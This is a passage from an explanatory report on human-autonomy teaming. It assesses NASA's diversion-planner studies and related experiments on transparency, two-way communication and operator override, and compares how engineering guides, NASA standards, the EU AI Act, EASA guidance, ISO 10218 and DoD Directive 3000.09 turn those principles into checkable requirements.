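Participants also spent less of their viewing time on other displays when they had the features (9%, compared with 21% without them), though the difference narrowly missed significance. Strybel and colleagues had suggested that time on these displays might indicate how much people were verifying the planner's recommendations. Participants may have looked at the other displays less because the new table brought together information they previously had to look up elsewhere. But if they were checking the planner mainly against its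 own figures, they would be less likely to notice a fault in its data.

Participants also rated their workload about every eight minutes, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Shively later presented what appear to be the same ratings and described the drop in the average, from 2.3 without the features to 1.7 with them, as marginally significant (*p* = .07). Neither average is high, so the study provides little evidence about operators who are close to overload. Battiste and colleagues cite the eye data as further evidence of lower workload, but longer looks at the planner do not by themselves show that the work was easier.

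Five of the six participants changed the weight on distance for the lavatory fire, but only one changed any weights for the medical emergency. The preset weights in the medical play may already have been suitable, in which case the ability to change them added little for that event.

In *Human-Autonomy Teaming in a Flight Following Task*, his summary for the NATO working group, Shively (2017) concludes that the data suggest both potential advantages and disadvantages. This is fairer than a conclusion based only on the enthusiastic ratings would be.

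### What the design cannot show

The study tested the teaming features together, so it cannot show which of them helped participants. The on-screen checklist might have produced most of the gain in confidence. Participants liked it as much as anything else in the station (8.67 out of 9), and a designer could add a checklist without adopting any theory of teamwork.

The plainer version of the planner was also partly transparent. Brandt and colleagues write that both versions displayed a window on the map with the airport's weather, runway information and reasons for the recommendation. Strybel and colleagues describe the plainer version as having the weather but no reasons. If Brandt and colleagues are right, the study compared more transparency with less, which may have hidden some of the benefit of transparency.

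With six participants, a comparison like this has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is very large, at about 1.4 times the standard deviation of the individual changes. The many non-significant results are therefore weak evidence that the features made no difference. To have the same chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, the researchers would have needed about 34 participants.

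Opinion ratings are also less reliable when participants can tell which version the researchers have worked hardest on, because people often want to be encouraging, especially about a prototype they have spent a day with. The scripted problems concerned weather, passengers and aircraft, not the planner itself. The study therefore did not test the strongest case for transparency, when the machine makes a bad recommendation and the operator has to notice.

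Brandt and colleagues acknowledged much of this. They called it an initial study with a small sample, meant to demonstrate the features and collect feedback, which it did.

### Twelve pilots on the flight deck

NASA then put the planner, alerts and plays on a tablet in a Boeing 737 simulator. Twelve airline pilots each flew three scenarios with the teaming features and three without, with problems that ranged from mild to severe. Without the features, the tablet listed four possible airports but did not explain them, and the pilots used paper checklists.

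Battiste and colleagues report that pilots again preferred the features, but that ratings of situation awareness, workload and trust did not differ between versions. In the abstract, however, they write that pilots reported lower workload. The two statements may be based on different evidence, such as comments after the flights and ratings after each scenario. The ratings are more useful for judging the features because pilots rated each version separately.

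The extra time seen in the ground station did not recur. With the features, pilots took almost exactly as long to resolve a problem as they did without them, although they spent more of that time looking at the tablet and less looking at paper documents. Perhaps the on-screen checklist saved as much time as pilots spent reading the planner's reasons.

Five of the twelve pilots never moved a slider, the planner's main means of two-way communication, and two moved one in only a single scenario. In the most severe events, four pilots accepted the planner's first choice with the features and six did so without them. The features may have helped pilots reject a poor choice, or they may have encouraged disuse by leading pilots to reject a good one. The counts alone cannot show which happened, and they differ by only two pilots.

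Pilots who spent a larger share of their time on the tablet reported lower workload when the features were on. The researchers suggested that pilots, who had received little training on the tools, differed in how much they used them. This could explain why the averages did not change. But lower workload could also have led to more tablet use, because a pilot with less to do has more time to look at a tablet.

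### When the requirements pull in different directions

A US Army experiment, reported in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to separating the requirements because it varied transparency and control over handoffs independently. Twenty-four Army aviators, averaging about 2,600 flying hours, did four simplified cockpit tasks at once: tracking a target, watching warning lights, answering radio calls and managing fuel.

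The software estimated workload from a model of the tasks and offered to take over a task when the load became too high. In the voluntary condition, the pilot decided whether to hand over the task, while in the forced condition the software took it. Each pilot worked with both kinds of handoff, with and without a display of the automation's state and reasons.

| Outcome | Effect of the transparent display | Effect of voluntary handoffs |
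|---|---|---|
| Workload | Higher, with less efficient multitasking | Depended on the display |
| Situation awareness | Lower comprehension and anticipation | Better comprehension across handoffs |
| Trust | No significant effect | Better calibrated reliance |

Voluntary handoffs without the transparent display gave the best results overall, and forced handoffs with the display gave the worst. Vogl and colleagues had predicted the opposite effect for transparency, expecting it to reduce workload and improve situation awareness. They recommend voluntary handoffs by default, with the transparent display available on demand or in selected phases of flight.

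This is good evidence for operator direction and a reason for caution about transparency, but the setting was unfavourable to the display. Pilots already had four tasks competing for their attention, and the display was one more panel to scan. By contrast, the vehicle-planning experiments, where added reasons improved decisions, gave people a recommendation and reasons that helped them judge it. The cockpit simulation was also low-fidelity, and the software inferred workload from the known script of events, not from the pilots.

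The result also affects how to interpret NASA's study, because a comparison that tests all the requirements together could show no difference if one requirement helped and another hindered.

### Whether people and machines do better together

The wider literature has similar gaps. O'Neill and colleagues reviewed 76 empirical papers on human-autonomy teams and grouped them by what the researchers had varied, such as the agent's characteristics, the make-up of the team, training and communication. According to *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), the review found that most of the studies took place in laboratories and had limited real-world applicability. O'Neill and colleagues also included only studies in which the machine had its own role and some freedom to act. A planner that only ranks airports might not qualify, so the results may not apply to it.

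In a 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues examined the more basic question of whether people and machines perform better together than separately. They compared the team with the human alone and with whichever of the two performed better alone. Suppose a dispatcher alone picks an acceptable airport 80% of the time, the planner alone 85%, and the two together 83%. The team does better than the dispatcher but worse than the planner, so the airline would get better results from the planner alone.

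Across the 106 experiments, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone by 0.23. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

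NASA did not measure how well the dispatchers or the planner performed alone, so nobody knows which case applies. The answer could vary by event, because a dispatcher may have better information about local hospitals and the planner about fuel. Only three of the experiments in the meta-analysis assigned separate subtasks to the person and the AI in advance. Their average result was positive but too uncertain to show a benefit. The meta-analysis therefore provides little evidence on the division of work, which is central to NASA's approach.

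Some newer experiments measure how well whole teams perform with language models. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Dell'Acqua and colleagues had 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble develop product ideas, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Judges scored solutions from pairs without AI 0.24 standard deviations higher than those from individuals without AI. Against the same baseline, individuals with AI scored 0.37 higher and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. On this task, AI helped at least as much as a human partner, but participants did not have to handle an emergency or follow a fast-moving situation.

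*Collaborating with AI Agents* went beyond judges' ratings by running the resulting advertisements online, where people saw them about five million times. Despite the differences in text and image quality, advertisements from human-AI teams and human teams performed similarly overall. In the control task where people talked less to their AI teammate, human-AI teams performed worse than human teams. The effect of an AI teammate therefore seems to depend heavily on the task. None of these experiments isolates NASA's three requirements.

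Two military simulations are closer to the dispatcher's work. In *A Cognitive Efficiency Approach to Assessing Workload-Performance Tradeoffs in Human-Autonomy Teams*, 28 military personnel completed ten missions, alternating between working with and without a system that suggested when to switch tasks and let them divide work flexibly. The system improved performance relative to workload, though the benefit varied by role and team. This measure can improve when people report less workload but perform no better, so studies that use it should also report performance and workload separately.

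*Towards safe collaboration between autonomous pilots and human crews* compared two automated pilots on a simulated surveillance mission at sea. One followed waypoints and relied on the human operator to steer it away from enemy ships. The other avoided the ships by itself, which reduced damage to the aircraft but lengthened the mission. This is some evidence against leaving every decision to the operator. Trials should also measure more than one outcome, because on speed alone the pilot that better protected the aircraft would have looked worse.

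### What a decisive test would look like

Strybel and colleagues say evaluations must include operators with different levels of skill, normal and abnormal situations, long-term use and enough participants to detect changes in performance. They also call for evaluations to compare alternative designs and to measure behaviour and performance as well as opinion. Their own study met few of these conditions, but the list is a good starting point.

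A trial of the diversion planner would first have to separate the three requirements. This is harder than it sounds, because NASA's sliders both display the weights and let the operator change them. One solution is to let the dispatcher state priorities without seeing how the planner uses them:

| Requirement | Version without it | Version with it |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way communication | The dispatcher accepts or rejects an airport | The dispatcher can also correct facts, state priorities and propose airports |
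| Transparency | The screen gives the airport and route | The screen adds the main reason, expected times and problems with the data |
| Operator direction | The division of tasks is fixed | The dispatcher can move tasks to or from the planner during the scenario |

Combining these versions in every possible way gives eight conditions. Each requirement is present in four and absent in the other four, so the same participants can provide evidence on all three.

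The planner should also fail without warning, for example because a weather feed stops or a hospital record is wrong. Only the first failure would be a real surprise, because participants would then expect another. Researchers would therefore have to test each person in only one condition, which takes a larger sample. If 60% of dispatchers caught the first fault without a particular feature and 80% caught it with the feature, an experiment would need about 80 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With eight conditions, that means about 20 people in each, or 160 in total. The experiment would need more people if the requirements affect each other strongly, as transparency and handoffs did in the Army experiment.

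Recruiting 160 working dispatchers would be difficult, so researchers could use students to eliminate unpromising combinations, then test the rest with dispatchers. The final comparison should not rely on students, because much of the case for two-way communication is that an experienced operator has information the planner lacks.

To measure decisions objectively, a separate panel of dispatchers could agree beforehand which airports are acceptable for each event, without seeing the planner's ranking. The researchers would record whether participants chose an acceptable airport, how long the patient took to reach suitable care and how much fuel remained on landing. They would also count how often participants rejected good recommendations. Running the same events with the planner alone and with dispatchers alone would show whether dispatchers and the planner together do better than either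 alone.

Training would have to last much longer than three and a half hours, because a dispatcher who has just learned to use the planner has little reason to trust it too much. The first fault should come after several weeks of correct recommendations, when participants may have stopped checking them.

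## Turning the principles into requirements that can be checked

A large enough experiment could show whether a transparent planner helps dispatchers, but an airline still has to tell its supplier what to build. "The system shall be transparent" is too vague for a contract. The supplier might think showing an airport's name and one reason is enough, while the airline expects to see every weight and rating, and no test could settle the dispute.

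### From a principle to a testable statement

A requirement that people can check names the event that triggers it, what the machine must then do, a time limit and a test. For the diversion planner, the three principles might become the following, with invented numbers:

| | Transparency | Two-way communication | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The planner recommends an airport using data older than twice the normal update interval | The dispatcher reports a fact that contradicts the planner's data, such as a full trauma centre | The dispatcher cancels a route that the planner has sent but the pilot has not yet accepted |
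| Response | Shows beside the airport's name which data are old, their age and how often they normally update | Shows the fact as it has recorded it and the new ranking, and leaves the weights unchanged | Withdraws the route, keeps the flight on the last agreed one, and shows "not confirmed" until the pilot's tablet acknowledges this |
| Time limit | 1 second after the recommendation appears | 5 seconds after the entry | 2 seconds to send the withdrawal |
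| Test | Stop each data feed in turn and look for the message | Enter 20 scripted facts and compare the rankings with answers worked out beforehand | Cancel 50 times, ten of them with the data link down, and compare both screens |

The message gives the normal update interval because a report's age alone did not help people in the convoy experiment. The weights stay unchanged so that one full hospital does not distort later rankings.

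These tests check only the machine. A warning can appear within a second and still go unread, so the airline needs a second requirement, for instance that at least 90% of trained dispatchers notice the warning before they send the route. If ten dispatchers try it and all ten notice, the true rate could still be as low as 74%, at the 95% confidence level. To show at least 90% at the same confidence level, 29 out of 29 dispatchers would have to notice, or 45 out of 46.

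The time limit should come from the task. In the drone example, everything had to fit into 12 seconds, and UN Regulation 157 gives drivers about 10. If developers choose a limit because their software already meets it, passing the test proves little.

A precise requirement can still be wrong. If weather reports normally arrive every hour, the transparency requirement does not require the planner to flag a report that is an hour and fifty minutes old, which may be far too old when fog is forming. But a forecaster who reads the requirement can object to its number much more easily than to a word like "transparent".

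Official requirements are often precise in one part and vague in another. Mavridou and colleagues quote a US aviation regulation that requires warnings to provide "timely" cues through at least two senses. An inspector can quickly confirm that a warning flashes and sounds, but has to analyse the task to decide whether it is timely. They also quote a Federal Aviation Administration design standard that recommends adaptive automation once the user ignores "a critical amount of information", which nobody can test until someone defines the amount.

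### Interdependence analysis

Before writing such statements, designers need to know which ones the job requires. Coactive design, the approach built on observability, predictability and directability, includes a procedure for this called interdependence analysis:

1. Break the job into tasks and list the capacities that each task needs.
2. Rate each team member as a possible performer of each task. A member may be able to do all of it, do it with less than full reliability, contribute but need help, or be unable to do it.
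3. Rate what the other members could add. Their help may be essential, make the result more reliable, make the work more efficient, or be impossible.
4. For each combination worth supporting, write down what each party must be able to see, predict and direct.

Part of the analysis for a medical diversion might look like this:

| Task | Who can do it | Who can help | What they must see | What they must predict | What they must direct |
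|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find airports within fuel range | The planner reliably; the dispatcher slowly | The dispatcher, who may know of a closed runway | The fuel figure and its age | How soon the list will change as fuel burns | The dispatcher can add or remove an airport |
| Compare medical care | Neither reliably alone | Each can help the other | Which hospital facts the planner lacks | How a correction would change the ranking | The dispatcher corrects facts; the planner asks for missing ones |
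| Send the route | Either | The pilot, who can check it against conditions on board | Whether the pilot has received it | Whether the planner will send it unprompted, and when | The dispatcher can hold or withdraw it |

Each of the last three columns lists draft requirements. The row on medical care leads to the requirement that the planner accept a correction, and the last row leads to the requirement on withdrawing a route.

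Interdependence analysis is most useful where the machine can do a task alone. A conventional division of labour would only assign the fuel range calculation to the planner. With interdependence analysis, designers also consider who could help, and so find the soft dependency on a dispatcher who knows about a closed runway. The analysis also shows where the team has only one way to do something. If the planner fails, the dispatcher can work out the fuel range only if the fuel figure is available outside the planner.

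The ratings are the designers' own judgments, though, and designers who overrate their planner will see little need for it to get help. The tables also grow quickly. With 30 tasks and three team members, there are 90 combinations of task and performer, before counting who could help. And the analysis covers only the tasks and conditions the designers thought of.

### A guide for writing requirements and a standard for meeting them

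Designers can start with the *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (2018), in which McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues collected general requirements from published research and described how to adapt them to a particular system. Most of the team worked at MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government. They wrote the guide because developers rarely used the existing research when they built operational systems.

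The method has three steps. Engineers first interview at least three to five people in each role, for about 90 minutes each. They then label the interview notes with ten themes, including observability, directability, common ground and calibrated trust. Finally, they turn the labelled statements into requirements, either by making a general requirement specific or by starting from what the interviewees said.

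One general requirement is that the machine give the operator "the capability to redirect the automation's tasks in order to achieve operational goals". McDermott and colleagues turn this into two specific requirements for an autonomous telescope. The operator must be able to change the telescope's scan pattern and to redirect the system if it starts to close the dome. A tester can check the second requirement by starting to close the dome and trying to stop it. The requirements still need a time limit, which would depend on how fast the dome moves and why the operator might want it open.

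The guide also includes an interview for evaluating a finished system. In 2017 the team tried it on a version of IMPACT, the control station for a dozen vehicles. The station displayed a progress bar and described what its software agent was working on. But some plays started automatically, and operators had to investigate why. The software also did not explain why it could not satisfy an operator's preference. A single transparency score would have hidden that the station was fairly transparent about its progress but much less so about its reasons.

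McDermott and colleagues made their list deliberately general and warn that its requirements may contradict one another, because no single system needs them all. A supplier who copied the whole list into a contract would therefore be misusing it. Some requirements also combine several conditions, so an engineer has to split them before anyone can test them.

NASA's human-system standard for spaceflight is more formal, and programmes can write it into contracts. NASA (2026) approved the latest revision of the human factors volume in July. Much like the MITRE guide, the standard defines tailoring as selecting the applicable requirements and making them verifiable. For example, if a general requirement uses the word "effective" and analysis shows that a critical task must take less than 20 seconds, the tailored version specifies that limit. The new wording must still serve the purpose of the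 original.

One of the standard's requirements would have helped in the invented fog case. NASA requires that the system "provide visual indication when a data parameter is stale, missing, unavailable, or unknown", because operators must know when a display has stopped receiving live data. The 2026 revision's change log lists no change to this requirement. A programme still has to decide how old data can be before they count as stale, since a limit that suits cabin pressure would make little sense for a weekly inventory.

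A programme documents compliance in a table of every requirement, marking whether each one applies and why. NASA also requires analyses of the crew's tasks and possible human errors, and repeated tests with people throughout development. These requirements matter because a team that first tests its display with astronauts at the end will find problems when they are expensive to fix.

The two documents can also conflict. Under one of MITRE's general requirements, the machine must not hinder operators from exceeding normal operating limits when they judge this necessary. A NASA requirement that Mavridou and colleagues quote lets operators modify the system's configuration only within its safety and performance limits. This resembles the difference between Boeing's and Airbus's flight controls. An engineer who draws on both documents has to decide which approach suits the system.

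### What 361 requirements contain

Mavridou and colleagues examined what such documents cover as a whole. They began with 72 candidate sources and kept 14, including the MITRE guide, NASA's standard, aviation rules, industrial-robot standards and research papers. Two researchers extracted requirements independently and initially agreed on 87% of their decisions. The team sorted the resulting 361 requirements into 6 categories and 21 subcategories.

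To test the scheme on other material, they collected 448 more requirements from 19 sources, covering aviation, emergency response, healthcare, manufacturing, defence and social robots. They placed 412 (92%) in existing subcategories. The other 36 each fitted one of the six broad categories but needed new subcategories, such as one for monitoring the robot's performance.

The subcategories closest to NASA's three principles, and to failures of the machine, contained the following:

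| Subcategory | First set (361) | Second set (448) |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility of the system's status | 35 | 40 |
| Visibility of the human's status | 5 | 14 |
| Transparency of decisions | 23 | 23 |
| Monitoring of human performance | 9 | 15 |
| Override and shutdown | 11 | 4 |
| Recovery from failure | 11 | 1 |
| Notice that a problem is beyond a decision aid's ability | 3 | 0 |

In the first set, requirements about seeing the machine's status outnumber those about seeing the human's status by seven to one. In the second set the ratio is about three to one, so the size of the imbalance depends on the sources. "Human status" includes informal priorities as well as fatigue and attention. One requirement is that users be able to tell the machine about these priorities and changes in them, which is a basic part of two-way communication.

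Five experts in human-robot teamwork, human factors and requirements engineering reviewed the scheme. They found it coherent and practical, but noted that the requirements specified little about what a robot should know about its human teammate. They also thought a robot may sometimes need to take over, which challenges the assumption that control flows only from human to robot. All five thought that monitoring the human was essential but difficult, for much the same reasons that overload detectors are unreliable.

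The challenge to one-way control is reasonable, but it makes precise requirements more important. A requirement such as "The robot may take over when necessary" would give the developer almost unlimited discretion. A usable requirement would state the hazard, the latest moment the person can still act, what the robot may do, and how it returns control. The developers of the F-16's ground-collision system could specify all four, but the developers of a robot that judges whether a nurse is making a mistake probably could not.

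Mavridou and colleagues interpret the low numbers for failure, restart and override as a real gap in specifications. They may be right, but the number of requirements on a topic doesn't measure its importance. A single well-written requirement for a stop control may protect people better than 35 about status displays. The totals also depend on how writers divide their text. The MITRE guide lists one requirement about team members criticizing each other's procedures twice, in almost the same words, and an engineer could write a list of five displays as one requirement or as five. The choice of sources has a large effect too, since 39 of the 40 workspace requirements in the second set came from manufacturing.

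The taxonomy is more useful as a checklist. The three sample requirements for the diversion planner cover old data, corrections and cancelled routes. Checked against the 21 subcategories, they omit how the planner restarts after a fault and what it does when a problem is beyond its ability. The second omission is serious, because brittleness was the first of NASA's four problems, and only 3 of the 809 requirements are about a decision aid reporting its limits. The airline could add a requirement that the planner not rank airports when it lacks current weather for more than a third of them, and that it name the missing reports.

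### What official texts demand

Engineers can choose whether to follow a guide, but laws and official policies may leave them no choice. Four texts show how differently authorities treat the three principles:

| Text | Who must act | Two-way communication | Transparency | Operator direction | How they show compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Developers of high-risk AI; organisations that use it must assign competent staff | Not required | People can understand the system's abilities and limits, notice anomalies and interpret its output | People can disregard, override or reverse an output and stop the system safely | Conformity assessment, often by the developer itself |
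| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Defense Department bodies that develop or use the weapons | The weapon asks for operator input, or ends the engagement, if it cannot stay within its limits | Trained operators can readily understand the interface | Commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force | Testing, plus senior review for some weapons |
| EASA guidance (2024) | Companies seeking approval for machine-learning systems | For the closest form of teamwork, the system proposes alternatives and responds to a refusal | Explanations suit the user and the situation | The division of tasks can change during operation | Evidence for each objective in the guidance |
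| ISO 10218 (2025) | Robot manufacturers and the companies that install robots | Not required | Signals show operating modes and hazards | Stop controls, choice of mode and deliberate restart | Risk assessment, measurements and tests |

All four give people some way to stop or limit the machine. Article 14 requires that an overseer be able to reject a high-risk system's output or interrupt its operation with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. But it does not require the developer to let the overseer change the system's goal and have it plan again.

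The robot standards are easiest to check. ISO 10218 has one part for manufacturers and one for companies that install robots, and its 2025 edition absorbed an earlier specification for robots that share a workspace with people. One method in that specification keeps a moving robot far enough away to stop before a person reaches it. Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, the standard assumption. The robot approaches at 0.5 metres per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.4 to stop, and travels 0.1 metres while braking. The required distance is then:

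1.6 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.95 metres

Further allowances cover sensor error and how far a hand can reach before the sensors detect it. An inspector can measure each quantity. If the robot takes 0.6 seconds to stop instead of 0.4, the person alone covers another 0.32 metres before it stops, so the installer has to increase the distance or slow the robot down. The requirement can be this precise because the hazard is physical contact, and no comparable formula exists for the risk that a dispatcher accepts the wrong airport.

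The law gives more attention to transparency than to two-way communication, but its transparency requirements are hard to test. Article 14 requires developers to enable overseers to interpret the output correctly and to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine automatically. A company could nominally meet the second requirement with a warning screen. But programmers who knew about the risks of coding agents still approved actions without close review, so testing whether overseers catch planted errors would provide much better evidence.

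The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, is closer to NASA's idea of transparency. Where relevant, machines with self-evolving behaviour and varying levels of autonomy must communicate their planned actions, and the reasons for them, in a way operators can understand. They must also respond to people appropriately, for example through speech or gestures. A factory robot could therefore meet ISO 10218's limits on distance and force and still need further work on its communication.

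Only the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) covers two-way communication in detail. Its 2024 guidance distinguishes assistance, where the system supports a person's decision, from human-AI teaming, which includes cooperation and collaboration. In cooperation, the system works under a predefined division of tasks. In collaboration, the person and system solve a problem together and can change that division as they go. Under the guidance, a collaborative system should identify a poor strategy, argue for a better one, and respond appropriately if the user rejects it.

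NASA's diversion planner would probably count as assistance under this scheme, because it recommends airports and leaves the decision to the dispatcher. The most demanding communication objectives would then not apply to it, even though NASA built it to demonstrate teaming. An airline that wanted those communication features would have to write them into its own contract. It would also have to define a "poor strategy", perhaps as a route that lands the patient more than ten minutes later than an available alternative with equally good care.

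The EASA guidance is not binding. In November 2025 the agency began consulting on formal specifications based on it, partly to bring aviation into line with the AI Act. The Act requires future aviation rules on AI safety components to take account of its requirements for high-risk systems, rather than applying Article 14 to aircraft directly.

Article 14's duties were due to apply from August 2026 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as lifts. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had come into force and moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Developers have more time, but they also need the detailed European standards meant to turn phrases like "effectively overseen" into requirements an assessor can check. Slow progress on those standards was a main reason for the delay.

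The American text is the least definite. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, covers both weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves and weapons that attack only targets an operator has chosen. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander may exercise that judgment without manual control, by deciding where, when and for how long a weapon operates. The word "appropriate" lets the department adapt the rule to different weapons, but it also leaves outsiders unable to tell from the text whether a given design complies.

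Under the testing requirements, a weapon must complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or ask the operator for more input. Testers can check this by jamming a sensor or moving a target out of the permitted area. Senior officials must also approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

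In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* says this gives the policy its first fixed revision cycle. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* said the update was still pending in July and argued for tighter definitions, because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". The deadline was 3 September, so anyone designing to the 2023 wording should check whether it has been replaced.

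A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask how the department would limit the risks of a rapid update if it sped up deployment, shortened testing or reduced the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes his warning that weaker safeguards and reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian harm. Shorter testing would matter even if the requirement for human judgment stayed word for word the same, because the department would have less evidence that a weapon meets it.
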